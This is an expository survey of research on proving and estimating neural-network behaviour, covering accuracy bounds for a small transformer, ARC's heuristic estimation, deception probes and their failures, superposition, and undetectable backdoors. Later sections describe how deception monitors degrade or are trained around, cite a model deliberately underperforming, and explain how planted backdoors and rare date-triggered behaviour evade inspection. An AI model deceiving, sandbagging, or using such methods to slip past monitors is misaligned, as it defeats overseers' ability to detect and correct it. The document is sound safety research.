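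These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this because existing methods give inconsistent results in practice. The worst-case results also don't rule out proving that a particular circuit is robust, which is all the greedy algorithm needs at each step.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) uses the same greedy search to find which pixels of an image are enough to fix a network's answer, but speeds up the proofs by working on a smaller network. It merges units that behave alike and bounds the resulting error, so that anything proved for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the smaller network is too crude, it restores some of the units and continues. A similar approach might speed up proofs about circuits, but it would need adapting, because merging units blurs the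 components that the circuit is supposed to consist of.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) deals with a different source of error, the choice of examples used to find the circuit. If removing a few images from the dataset would have produced a different circuit, the original one is weak evidence about the network. The method repeats the search on many random subsets of the data, keeps the components on which the results agree clearly enough, and leaves the rest undecided. It can then certify that the circuit would stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. This guarantee covers the circuit's stability but not its agreement with the network, and a circuit could have either property without the other.

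## Short proofs and estimates of a whole model's performance

Knowing how a model's mechanism works can also shorten a proof about the model's overall accuracy. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN uses no information about how a network solves its task, so it can't take the shortcuts that the network's own method makes possible. In 2024 Gross and colleagues tried to take those shortcuts with the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Their claims have the form

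accuracy ≥ b

where accuracy is the share of the 16.8 million possible sequences that the model answers correctly. Unlike a limit that must hold for every input, this kind of claim allows some inputs to fail and doesn't identify them.

Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and computes b, and a written argument that, for any weights, b is never higher than the true accuracy. The researchers' beliefs about the mechanism guided the program's design, but the argument doesn't assume that those beliefs are correct. If they had misunderstood the model, b would have been disappointingly low but still a valid lower bound. They measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

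### How the model finds the largest number

The model has a single attention head and no ReLUs. It scores each of the 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. Three things affect the scores: which numbers the head attends to, what it copies from them, and a direct path from the last number in the sequence to the output.

Gross and colleagues multiplied out the weights to get a table of how much attention each number attracts for each possible last number. The main pattern is that larger numbers attract more attention. It is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern and hardly depends on the last number. The order of the numbers also barely matters, since removing its effect on attention changed the average accuracy from 99.92 to 99.93 percent. A second table shows the copying, in which attending to a number raises that number's score more than any other's.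 The exceptions are numbers up to about 6, and only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small.

The head's attention to a number grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one. In the sequence 40, 39, 10, 5, the head gives about 77 percent of its attention to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39. Sequences that repeat a number slightly below the largest are the hard ones. In 40, 39, 39, 39, for example, the share of attention on 40 falls to 53 percent.

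### From 140 trillion operations to two million

Running the model on every sequence takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent over 151 models trained from different random starting points.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that the model only mixes contributions from separate numbers. Take a sequence with largest number m, last number q and two others, a and b. For a particular wrong answer, let f(t) measure how strongly the number t pushes the model towards the right answer instead, in proportion to the attention t attracts. (The effect of the direct path can be divided among these terms.) The model prefers the right answer if

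f(m) + f(q) + f(a) + f(b) > 0

Twice the left-hand side equals

[f(m) + f(q) + 2·f(a)] + [f(m) + f(q) + 2·f(b)]

The first bracket belongs to the sequence in which a occurs twice, and the second to the one in which b occurs twice. If the model gets both sequences right, both brackets are positive, so it also gets the original sequence right. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. There are about 87,000 ways to choose the largest, the last and a third number. This calculation ignores the small effect of order, so the program assumes the worst order.

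This proof takes about 2^25 operations, or 34 million, and establishes an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. Most of the missing 4.6 points come from sequences that the model gets right but the proof must count as failures. For example, if the model fails when 39 occurs twice, the proof also counts the sequence with one 39 and one 5 as a failure.

The work in this proof grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. That is manageable for 64 tokens, but for GPT-2's 50,257 the cube is about 10^14, while the square is only 2.5 billion. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for proofs that avoid checking every combination of three numbers. For each pair of largest and last numbers, these proofs assume the worst case for all sufficiently small values of the third number. Small numbers attract little attention, so this assumption should weaken the bound only slightly.

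Other ways of shortening the proof weaken the bound more. The program has to find the worst case for different parts of the model separately, and those worst cases may require different values of the same number. Suppose a score is the sum of 10 − s and s + r, where s can be anything from 0 to 10 and r anything from −1 to 1. The true minimum is 9. Minimizing each part separately gives 0 and −1, for a total of −1, but the first minimum requires s = 10 and the second requires s = 0. The program can avoid this by taking the average of the second part over r, which is s, and moving it into the first part. The first part is then always 10, what remains of the second is at least −1, and the total is at least 9. This step raises the accuracy that the shorter proof establishes from 34.9 percent to 70.2 percent, and the proof then takes about 2^21 operations, or two million.

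| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Growth with number of tokens | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% | fifth power | 2^30 |
| At most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | cube | 2^14 |
| No combinations of three | 2^21 | 70.2% | square | 2^13 |
| Same, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 2^22 | 67.5% | square | 2^12 |
| Same, with cheaper bounds on attention and the direct path | 2^21 | 28.3% | square | 2^13 |

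The last column measures how much each proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers one would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour completely, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. The brute-force proof leaves 2^30 numbers to look up, one score for each of 64 answers on each of the 16.8 million sequences. Proofs that use more knowledge of the mechanism are shorter and leave fewer numbers to look up.

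Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found the same trade-off throughout. They also checked the approach on 604 more models, including some that handle sequences of other lengths. The last two proofs in the table save no work on this model. The work they require grows more slowly with model size, so they would save work only on larger models.

The accuracy a proof establishes can also be used to grade the explanation behind it, which is useful because interpretability researchers have few objective ways to compare two explanations of the same network. Among proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose attention followed the main pattern more closely. But the relationship was loose, accounting for only about 41 percent of the variation between models even for the kind of proof where it was clearest.

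### Noise at its worst

A proof has to replace the unexplained parts of a model with the values that most reduce its performance, rather than with zeros or averages. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

In the small network from earlier sections, suppose someone wants to know how often y is positive for a random point in the square, but understands only h1. Patching h2 to zero gives an estimate of 50 percent, but the true figure is 37.5 percent. Pessimal ablation has to allow for h2 = 2, and since h1 is never more than 2, the proof establishes only the trivial bound that y is positive at least 0 percent of the time.

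The part of a trained transformer that nobody understands is mostly small and looks like noise, but small errors can add up. If a unit adds 100 numbers, each with an error of 0.01 in an unknown direction, the worst total error is 1. If the directions are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. A second layer that adds 100 such results has a worst-case error of 100 and a typical error of about 1. Each such layer multiplies the ratio of worst-case to typical error by about ten.

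Gross and colleagues ran into this when they tried to shorten the proof further. The attention table is a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out takes time, so they replaced each matrix with a simple approximation. Each approximation left a small error, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the accuracy they could prove fell to practically nothing. To prove more, they would have had to explain why the errors don't reinforce one another. They suspect that for many networks no short explanation exists.

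### Assuming no structure until somebody points it out

The Alignment Research Center, which helped fund this work, concluded from it that proof is the wrong goal for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must allow for every way in which the parts of a network could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with how the network works. Ruling those out means proving a lack of structure, which is notoriously difficult even in pure mathematics. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though mathematicians expect it because there is no known reason for any digit to be more common than another.

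The centre proposes to accept that kind of reasoning. A heuristic estimate assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a relationship, and is then revised. In the small network, each hidden unit is zero half the time. If the two are unrelated, h1 is positive and h2 is zero in 25 percent of cases. Both are positive in another 25 percent, and h1 is larger in half of those. The estimate for how often y is positive is 37.5 percent, which is exactly right.

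Assuming that h1 and h2 are unrelated also gives the wrong estimate of how often their sum exceeds 2.5. The estimate is about 1.3 percent, but several of the earlier proofs showed that the sum never exceeds 2.5. The estimate drops to zero once we account for x2 raising one unit exactly as much as it lowers the other.

*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) applies this idea to a transformer like the one Gross and colleagues studied, except that it picks the largest of ten different numbers. There are about 5 × 10^17 possible sequences, too many to run. The method instead tracks the likely distribution of values through the model, summarising each distribution by ten numbers: the average of its lowest tenth, of its next tenth, and so on. To add two quantities, it assumes they are independent, forms all 100 possible sums, sorts them, and averages each successive group of ten. It uses these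 summaries to estimate first the attention scores, then the attention shares, and finally the probability the model gives to the right answer.

The estimate took about three seconds and came to 99.992 percent, while the measured value was 99.990 percent. These figures are the average probability assigned to the right answer, so they are not directly comparable with the accuracies that Gross and colleagues proved. One close match on a nearly perfect model is weak evidence, because many crude methods would also give an answer near 100 percent. Wu therefore added random noise to the weights to make 100 worse models. On those, the estimates followed the true performance but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Most of them overstated performance, which a sound proof cannot do.

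### Surprise accounting

If an explanation needn't be a proof, one needs another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. The Alignment Research Center suggests adding up how much luck is left over:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

An event of probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits, so correctly guessing one coin toss has a surprise of one bit. The first term counts the surprise of things in the explanation that happened to work out for no stated reason, and the second counts the surprise that is still unexplained. These terms correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but the terms can be added because both are in bits.

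The centre's example is an ordinary circuit of logic gates, not part of a neural network, with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates, which swap true and false. A final OR gate combines the halves. The wiring looks random, but the output is true for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs counts as a fair coin toss that came up true, which adds 1 bit. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

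A simple partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR. An OR of two random values is true three quarters of the time. Noticing that the gate was an OR and not an AND costs one bit, and each output now has a surprise of log2(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits:

1 + 256 × 0.415 ≈ 107.25 bits

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Where the eight inputs enter, there is a NOT gate in exactly one of the two halves every time. At each of the seven later connections, the halves either both have one or both lack one. Corresponding values therefore start out as exact opposites. At the next layer, if the type of each gate is random, corresponding gates match half the time, which destroys the relationship, and differ half the time, which preserves it. The correlation goes from −1 to −0.5, then −0.25, and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of a true output from 75 to 78.125 percent.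 The pattern covers 15 pairs and so costs 15 more bits:

16 + 256 × 0.356 ≈ 107.17 bits

Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the other way round. By a standard rule of logic, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always computes the exact opposite of the top half. One of them is always true, and so is their OR. The seven pairs of gates cost seven more bits, and nothing is left to explain:

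23 + 0 = 23 bits

This last explanation is a proof, though the method doesn't require one. The author built the circuit by generating the top half at random and copying its negation into the bottom half, so probably no better explanation exists. In general, the search can stop when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour.

The centre hopes to find explanations of neural networks automatically, by gradually adjusting the explanations to reduce the total surprise. Its own example suggests this could be difficult. The pattern of NOT gates made up two thirds of the full answer, measured in bits, but finding it lowered the total surprise by less than a tenth of a bit. A search guided only by immediate improvement could easily have discarded the pattern just before the step that lowered the total by 84 bits.

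### Competing with sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete standard. The usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that every network has an explanation, about as long as its list of weights, that lets a program estimate the average at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. The program has to work from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. The explanation is for the program, and people may not be able to understand it.

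The centre has no formal definition of reasoning from structure, but it gives an example. Suppose a network takes 100 bits as input, a first rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, and the output is 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. A person would conclude that the output is probably always 1. The program should count those hundred outputs and still assume 0 for all other inputs, because it has no argument connecting the tested inputs to the rest. Without a good explanation of the network, such a program's estimate can be far worse than one from sampling.

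The conjecture also has to rule out "explanations" that simply state the average output. The centre therefore requires the program to answer a family of related questions about the network, chosen at random after the explanation is fixed.

Sampling is hard to improve on for estimating the probability of common events, but it is almost useless for very rare ones. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No feasible number of ordinary tests would reveal the abnormal behavior, but it becomes certain once 2032 arrives.

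The main result so far concerns untrained networks, whose weights are still random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of ordinary layered networks of this kind on random inputs, without running the networks. (Gabriel Wu, who wrote the estimator for the largest of ten numbers, is a different person.)

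The small network shows the first step. Suppose x1 and x2 now follow the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x1 + x2 also follows a bell curve, with variance 2, and a textbook formula gives the mean of its positive part:

mean of h1 = √2 / √(2π) ≈ 0.564

The mean of h2 is the same, so the mean of h1 + h2 is about 1.128. Sampling would need roughly 14,000 inputs to estimate this to within about 0.01.

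Deeper layers are harder because h1 is zero half the time, so it no longer follows a bell curve. But a unit in the next layer of a wide network adds up hundreds of such values, and sums of many weakly related values roughly follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues track the remaining differences with numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones measure how pairs of units vary together. The third and higher orders are zero for a perfect bell curve, so they measure the departure from it. Tracking more orders makes the method more accurate but takes more computation.

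For networks of a fixed depth, the paper proves that its best method reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks 256 units wide, the method was still about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four, but with eight layers its most elaborate version was less efficient than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has optimised the code for real hardware.

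The advantage was largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did. They gave the method about as much computation as running the model on 5,695 random inputs. With that many samples, guessing zero is better than sampling once the true probability drops below about one in 5,700. Their method's typical error was under 30 percent for probabilities of about two in a million, a hundred times smaller than that threshold.

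They also used the estimates to train a network eight units wide to imitate a random network twice as wide, adjusting its weights to reduce the estimated error rather than the measured error. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. In principle, the same approach could train a model to avoid a dangerous event that never occurs in the training examples.

The method depends on the weights being random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and someone would have to specify which ones the method should track. The centre wants to update that information at every step of training, which it calls much more difficult than its work so far. The centre's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that even with random weights, the method breaks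 down as networks get deeper, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, starting with networks of eight hidden layers.

For trained language models, evidence on rare events comes from transformers with one to four layers. In the centre's experiments, methods that extrapolated from activations beat plain sampling, but importance sampling gave the best results. Importance sampling still requires running the model. It searches for inputs likely to trigger the event, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them.

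### Tiny models that nobody fully understands

The random networks with four hidden layers have about 328,000 weights, but the same researchers can fail to analyse a trained network with only 432. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026, is a collection of trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The centre has spent the longest studying models that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

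The smallest of these has 10 parameters, two hidden units and a list of two numbers, a and b. It nearly matches a version that one can write by hand. After reading a, the hidden units of the handmade version are

h1 = ReLU(a), h2 = ReLU(−a)

The difference h1 − h2 is always a, so the network has stored the first number. When b arrives, the network combines it with that difference:

h1 = ReLU(b − a), h2 = ReLU(a − b)

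The active unit shows which number is larger, and the other number is the second largest. The handmade version is always right, while the trained one is wrong on about one in 13,000 lists, when the two numbers are almost equal.

The centre derived that error rate from the weights and then counted the surprise. The signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1, accounted for 14 bits. Four comparisons between coefficients added 4 bits, and two pairs of coefficients, each agreeing to within one part in 2^11, added 22, for a total of about 40. Training plausibly had to do about that much selection to make the coefficients agree so closely, so the centre considers this model fully understood.

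Its conclusions about the next model, which has 32 parameters, handles three numbers and is right 98.5 percent of the time, are less certain. Estimating that model's accuracy is about as efficient as sampling, but only because the researchers found approximate symmetries that reduced the number of cases.

The model with 432 parameters has 16 hidden units, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The researchers worked out what five of the units do. One holds approximately the largest number seen before the latest one, and others hold the largest number when one position is left out. Using the same principle, they built a larger network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. But most of the original model's other 11 units are connected to nearly everything, and the small errors in the description of the first five build up, much as they did for Gross and colleagues.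 The centre says that estimating this model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

This is discouraging for anyone hoping to estimate the behaviour of a language model with billions of parameters. It also suggests that the main obstacle to this approach is the structure that training creates, rather than the size of the network. Nobody yet has a general way to find that structure.

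### When an estimate deserves trust

An estimate that new information can overturn is not a guarantee, and the difference matters most for rare disasters. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three separate conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10^-18. Measuring them separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18.

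But if a single hidden mechanism causes all three conditions, the catastrophe has a probability of one in a million, and the Alignment Research Center's estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. Assuming independence is riskiest when a model has a mechanism nobody has noticed, which is the case that worries people. In this example, the samples would probably expose the error, since about three of them should show all three conditions at once. If the hidden mechanism acted only once in a trillion inputs, the samples would not reveal it, and the estimate would still be a million times too low.

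The centre replies that a thorough search for structure should make such surprises unlikely. This standard is reasonable in mathematics, where people rely on unproved conjectures that have survived long scrutiny. It is harder to apply to a newly trained network that nobody has scrutinised and whose training may have rewarded concealment.

A method's record of success on similar networks would help justify trusting its estimates. Researchers can check estimates of fairly common events by sampling, but accuracy on those events is little evidence of accuracy on events too rare to sample. A better test would be to plant rare triggers in trained networks and see whether the method finds them without prior information about them. Success on random networks is little evidence because they have no planted or learned mechanisms for the method to miss.

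Surprise accounting might show when a search is complete, but only for the behaviour being explained. A mechanism that never acts on the training inputs doesn't affect accuracy on them, so a complete explanation of that accuracy could leave it out. The Alignment Research Center expects to need to build explanations while the model trains, partly to catch such hidden triggers.

That plan makes independent checking difficult. Anyone who has the weights can rerun the program that Gross and colleagues used and get the same bound, but the centre's programs may have to accept the explanation without verifying it. The centre's reason is that training might try many candidates and keep one that behaves oddly by chance. A program that monitored the training could report this, but without a short proof. Requiring checkable explanations would multiply the computation by the number of parameters, which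 the centre doesn't expect to be feasible. Without them, an outside auditor would need the full training record or would have to trust the developer, which will matter if anyone proposes such estimates as evidence under a legal standard.

Training a model against the estimate creates another problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how the Alignment Research Center hopes to watch training for new structure, use that structure to improve the estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and then adjust the model to lower that estimate. The adjustment can lower the estimate by making the model safer or by moving it towards weights for which the estimate is too low. An estimator that was accurate before this training may not be accurate afterwards, so the final check should use a method that was not used in the training.

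Proofs and estimates can also be combined. Gross and colleagues suggest keeping their general approach but assuming that the leftover noise is typical rather than worst-case. The result would be a conditional claim, such as "if these errors are unrelated, the accuracy is at least 95 percent". This is weaker than a proof, but the assumption is explicit, and a critic can try to refute it by looking for inputs on which the errors reinforce one another.

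## Why a bound on numbers is not a bound on what a network is doing

Suppose verifiers scaled to large language models and could prove any true bound on a model's activations for every prompt it accepts. People who worry about these models want to rule out deception, planning or the pursuit of a hidden goal, but a verifier can only check formulas about numbers. Somebody would therefore still have to specify which activations correspond to, say, deception in that particular network. The verifier does not check whether this mapping is correct, and if it is wrong, a valid proof about the activations may not rule out deception.

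The usual map is a detector, also called a probe. Researchers collect activations from honest and dishonest answers and fit weights so that the score

d(h) = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + … + wn·hn

is high for the dishonest ones. This is a weighted sum of activations, so a cap on it is an internal limit of the simplest kind. To rule out deception on a domain D, one needs two statements:

bound: for every x in D, d(h(x)) ≤ t

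link: for every x in D, if the model deceives on x, then d(h(x)) > t

Together, the bound and its link to deception imply that the model never deceives on D. A verifier can prove the bound but can't process the link, because "deceives" has no formula. The evidence for the link comes from samples.

Verifying the link as well would require a precise definition of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says by default as a helpful assistant. For yes-or-no questions, one could write this as a comparison between two runs, but a verifier could then check the answers directly, without the detector. The detector is useful only where no such formula exists, and in those cases the link remains unproved.

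### When the detector tracks something else

Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested truthfulness detectors from earlier work on questions such as "What is 7+6?", with an instruction to answer in square brackets. Each test compared a correct answer that broke the instruction, such as "(13)", with a wrong answer that followed it, such as "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the detectors scored below 0.4, so they mostly rated the wrong answer as more truthful. The remaining detector scored 0.956 on this test but zero on another, in which a character in the prompt privately holds a false belief.

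A proved bound on a detector that tracks obedience would show that the model follows its instructions throughout D. The model could still lie when instructed to.

The researchers then trained a detector on examples that included instructions to give false answers, and it scored 1.000 on all three of their tests. They expect other misleading patterns remain. On Gemma 4, one of the older detectors also scored almost perfectly on the three tests, but scored 0.171 when both true and false answers followed a prompt to play someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther.

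A harder case is a lie that uses the same words as an honest answer. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) studied models that reply "I do not know the answer." to hazardous questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. On Llama and Qwen models, their three main detectors built from role-play by honest and deceptive characters did no better than random directions. Another detector, which compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, separated the lies from the honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third.

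Detectors sometimes generalise well. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one kind of falsehood also caught politically motivated ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. They clearly failed only on a model that deliberately underperformed at mathematics, where their AUROC was 0.63. These results are good evidence for using detectors as monitors. But AUROC is an average over sampled answers, and the link has to hold for every input in D.

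False alarms cause a different problem. *Position* (2026) found that deception detectors often respond to harmless sarcasm or recital. A false alarm from a monitor takes some of a reviewer's time, but in a proof, one false alarm anywhere in D makes the bound false, and the verifier will return the sarcastic answer as a counterexample. The obvious fix is to raise t until the proof succeeds, but that also lets more lies go undetected.

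### One concept in several places

There may be no single direction for deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained detectors on many pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and tested them on ten datasets. The standard detector had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. They also built a set of detectors aimed at particular types of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, and using the best of these for each dataset gave 0.797. That figure is inflated because they chose the detectors after seeing the results, but it suggests that different types of deception produce different signals inside the network.

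Refusal is a clearer example. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, then removed the direction for safety refusals from the model's activations. A detector reading that direction would now score zero on every input, so no verifier would be needed to show that the score stays below any cap above zero. Safety refusals largely disappeared, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

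Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together suppressed refusal much more broadly, so the kinds have something in common. A developer who knew all the relevant types of deception might therefore find a direction that covers most of them, but it is difficult to know the types in advance. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes the worst case, in which a model learns the same structure several times and stores each copy separately. It cites evidence that leading models often cannot recall in one language a fact they learned only in another. A detector fitted to lies in English could therefore plausibly miss the same lies in Korean.

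### Superposition

Finding every copy of a concept is harder because units do not each stand for one thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that networks do not naturally divide into meaningful parts by unit, attention head or layer. One reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept is a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations. As a result, according to *Representational Capacity* (2026), each concept spreads over many units, and each unit helps to represent many concepts.

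Two activations, u and v, can hold three concepts if the directions are spread evenly around a circle:

deception: (1, 0)

French text: (−0.5, 0.87)

arithmetic: (−0.5, −0.87)

A deception detector reads u, which is 1 for a deceptive answer in English. A deceptive answer in French adds the first two directions, which gives u = 0.5. On a domain of French text without arithmetic, the bound u ≤ 0.6 would hold even if every answer were deceptive. Later layers could still separate deceptive answers from honest ones, because an honest French answer gives u = −0.5.

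Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would fix this case. But if the deceptive French answer also involves arithmetic, the three directions cancel and both activations are zero, just as they are for an honest English answer without arithmetic. Networks can tolerate such collisions if the combinations are rare in training, but a proof has to cover every combination. In a real model, the directions are closer to perpendicular, so any two concepts interfere less, but there are far more concepts.

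Because of superposition, capping one unit is also a poor substitute for capping a concept. The cap would restrict everything else the unit helps to represent, and the concept could still be active through other units.

The network may not use the concepts people look for. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face using a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect. They also point out that a detector finds activations that correlate with a concept, whether or not the network uses them to produce its answer. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that what detects deception differs from what controls it.

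### When training has moved the concept

A developer who trains the model further needs a new proof, which may succeed for the wrong reason. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model against a fixed detector of harmful text. The detector's average score fell for both harmful and harmless text, until it no longer flagged anything harmful. The two kinds of text remained distinct inside the model, and a new detector would have separated them. A bound on the old detector's score would therefore have become easier to prove, even though the score no longer indicated whether text was harmful.

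This can also happen when nobody is training against the detector. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained detectors for four subjects, including harmful requests and personal information, on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the detectors' AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2 percent of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent, depending on the method. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports losses of 0.08 to 0.10 on a model with 3 billion parameters. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), detectors' performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps.

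This problem looks more manageable than the others. Duan realigned the old and new activations without labelled examples, and this repaired all 111 of the failed detectors that needed it. However, none of Duan's four subjects was deception, and realignment can only restore the link the detector had before. Anyone who renews the proof also has to retest the detector.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

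Putting the limit on a full explanation of the mechanism, instead of on a detector, may not work either, because the evidence may support many explanations at once, a problem called non-identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a system of logic gates. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one. A verifier can analyse a network this small completely, so opacity is not just a consequence of size.

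*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found similar disagreement in the smallest GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" with the right name. Mahale ran circuit searches with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections. About 48 percent of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44 percent in late ones. The circuits still agreed more often than random circuits of the same size, so they were not arbitrary. This is one model and one task, but two careful analysts could easily have put a limit on different parts of the model.

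More flexible maps make the problem worse. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on how one matches their parts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. It reports a perfect match on the same name-completion task with language models whose weights were still random. Allowing only weighted sums, as in the detector, avoids this, but some concepts may not take that form, and the detector would miss them.

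Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for a claim that a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, and the proofs about faithful circuits don't require the explanation to be unique. It is less reassuring for a prohibition, because another circuit may produce the same behaviour while the prohibited one stays inactive.

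### Planted behaviour that inspection cannot find

A dishonest developer can hide what a network does even from someone who can read all its weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let anyone with a secret key change a classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. It proves that, for certain networks with a single hidden layer and random hidden weights, no efficient program can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. One version of the proof assumes that lattice problems, which also underlie modern cryptography, have no fast solution, and another assumes the same about finding a faint pattern in random data.

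The result also restricts verifiers. Suppose a fast and sound verifier could certify 90 percent of the clean networks as robust, meaning that slight changes to an input don't change the answer. It would also have to certify about 90 percent of the backdoored ones, or its verdicts could be used to distinguish the two kinds, which the result rules out. But in a backdoored network every input has a slight change that flips the answer, so those certificates would be false. A fast, sound verifier must therefore decline to certify almost all of these networks, including the clean ones. This limit applies to typical members of the family, whereas NP-completeness concerns only the hardest networks.

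*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random, output fewer numbers than it receives, and stay fixed during training. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor lets the dishonest trainer find very different inputs with almost identical outputs. Honest networks of this kind contain such pairs too, but no efficient program can find them. Even someone with unlimited computing power could distinguish the backdoored networks from honest ones only slightly better than by guessing.

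These theorems do not cover ordinary language models, whose first layer is trained. The 2022 proof needs weights that follow a known random distribution, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the weights of a pretrained model do not. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) does cover language models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use.

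The results rule out a general guarantee that inspecting the weights will eventually reveal every hidden mechanism, so a clean inspection report is weaker evidence than it seems if the developer might be dishonest. They don't show that normal training produces undetectable behaviour by accident, or that every planted behaviour is hard to find. A proof that covers all the inputs in some region also still holds, even if someone has planted a behaviour in the network.

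### Limits that need no concepts

Many useful limits don't mention deception or goals. Suppose a hospital system has one part that reads doctors' notes and another that sets the rate of a drug pump. Engineers can specify that "the part that reads notes cannot affect the pump rate" without a theory of what the first part is computing, because they connected the pump and know what that output means. If the network has no path from the first part to the second, the limit holds regardless of superposition, even if the first part contains a backdoor.

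This is a good answer to the claim that every internal limit needs a map from concepts to activations. It covers limits that keep secret inputs from influencing a public output, limits on commands to machinery, and caps on how long a model can compute without producing readable text. In each case, people defined what the relevant inputs or outputs meant before training began.

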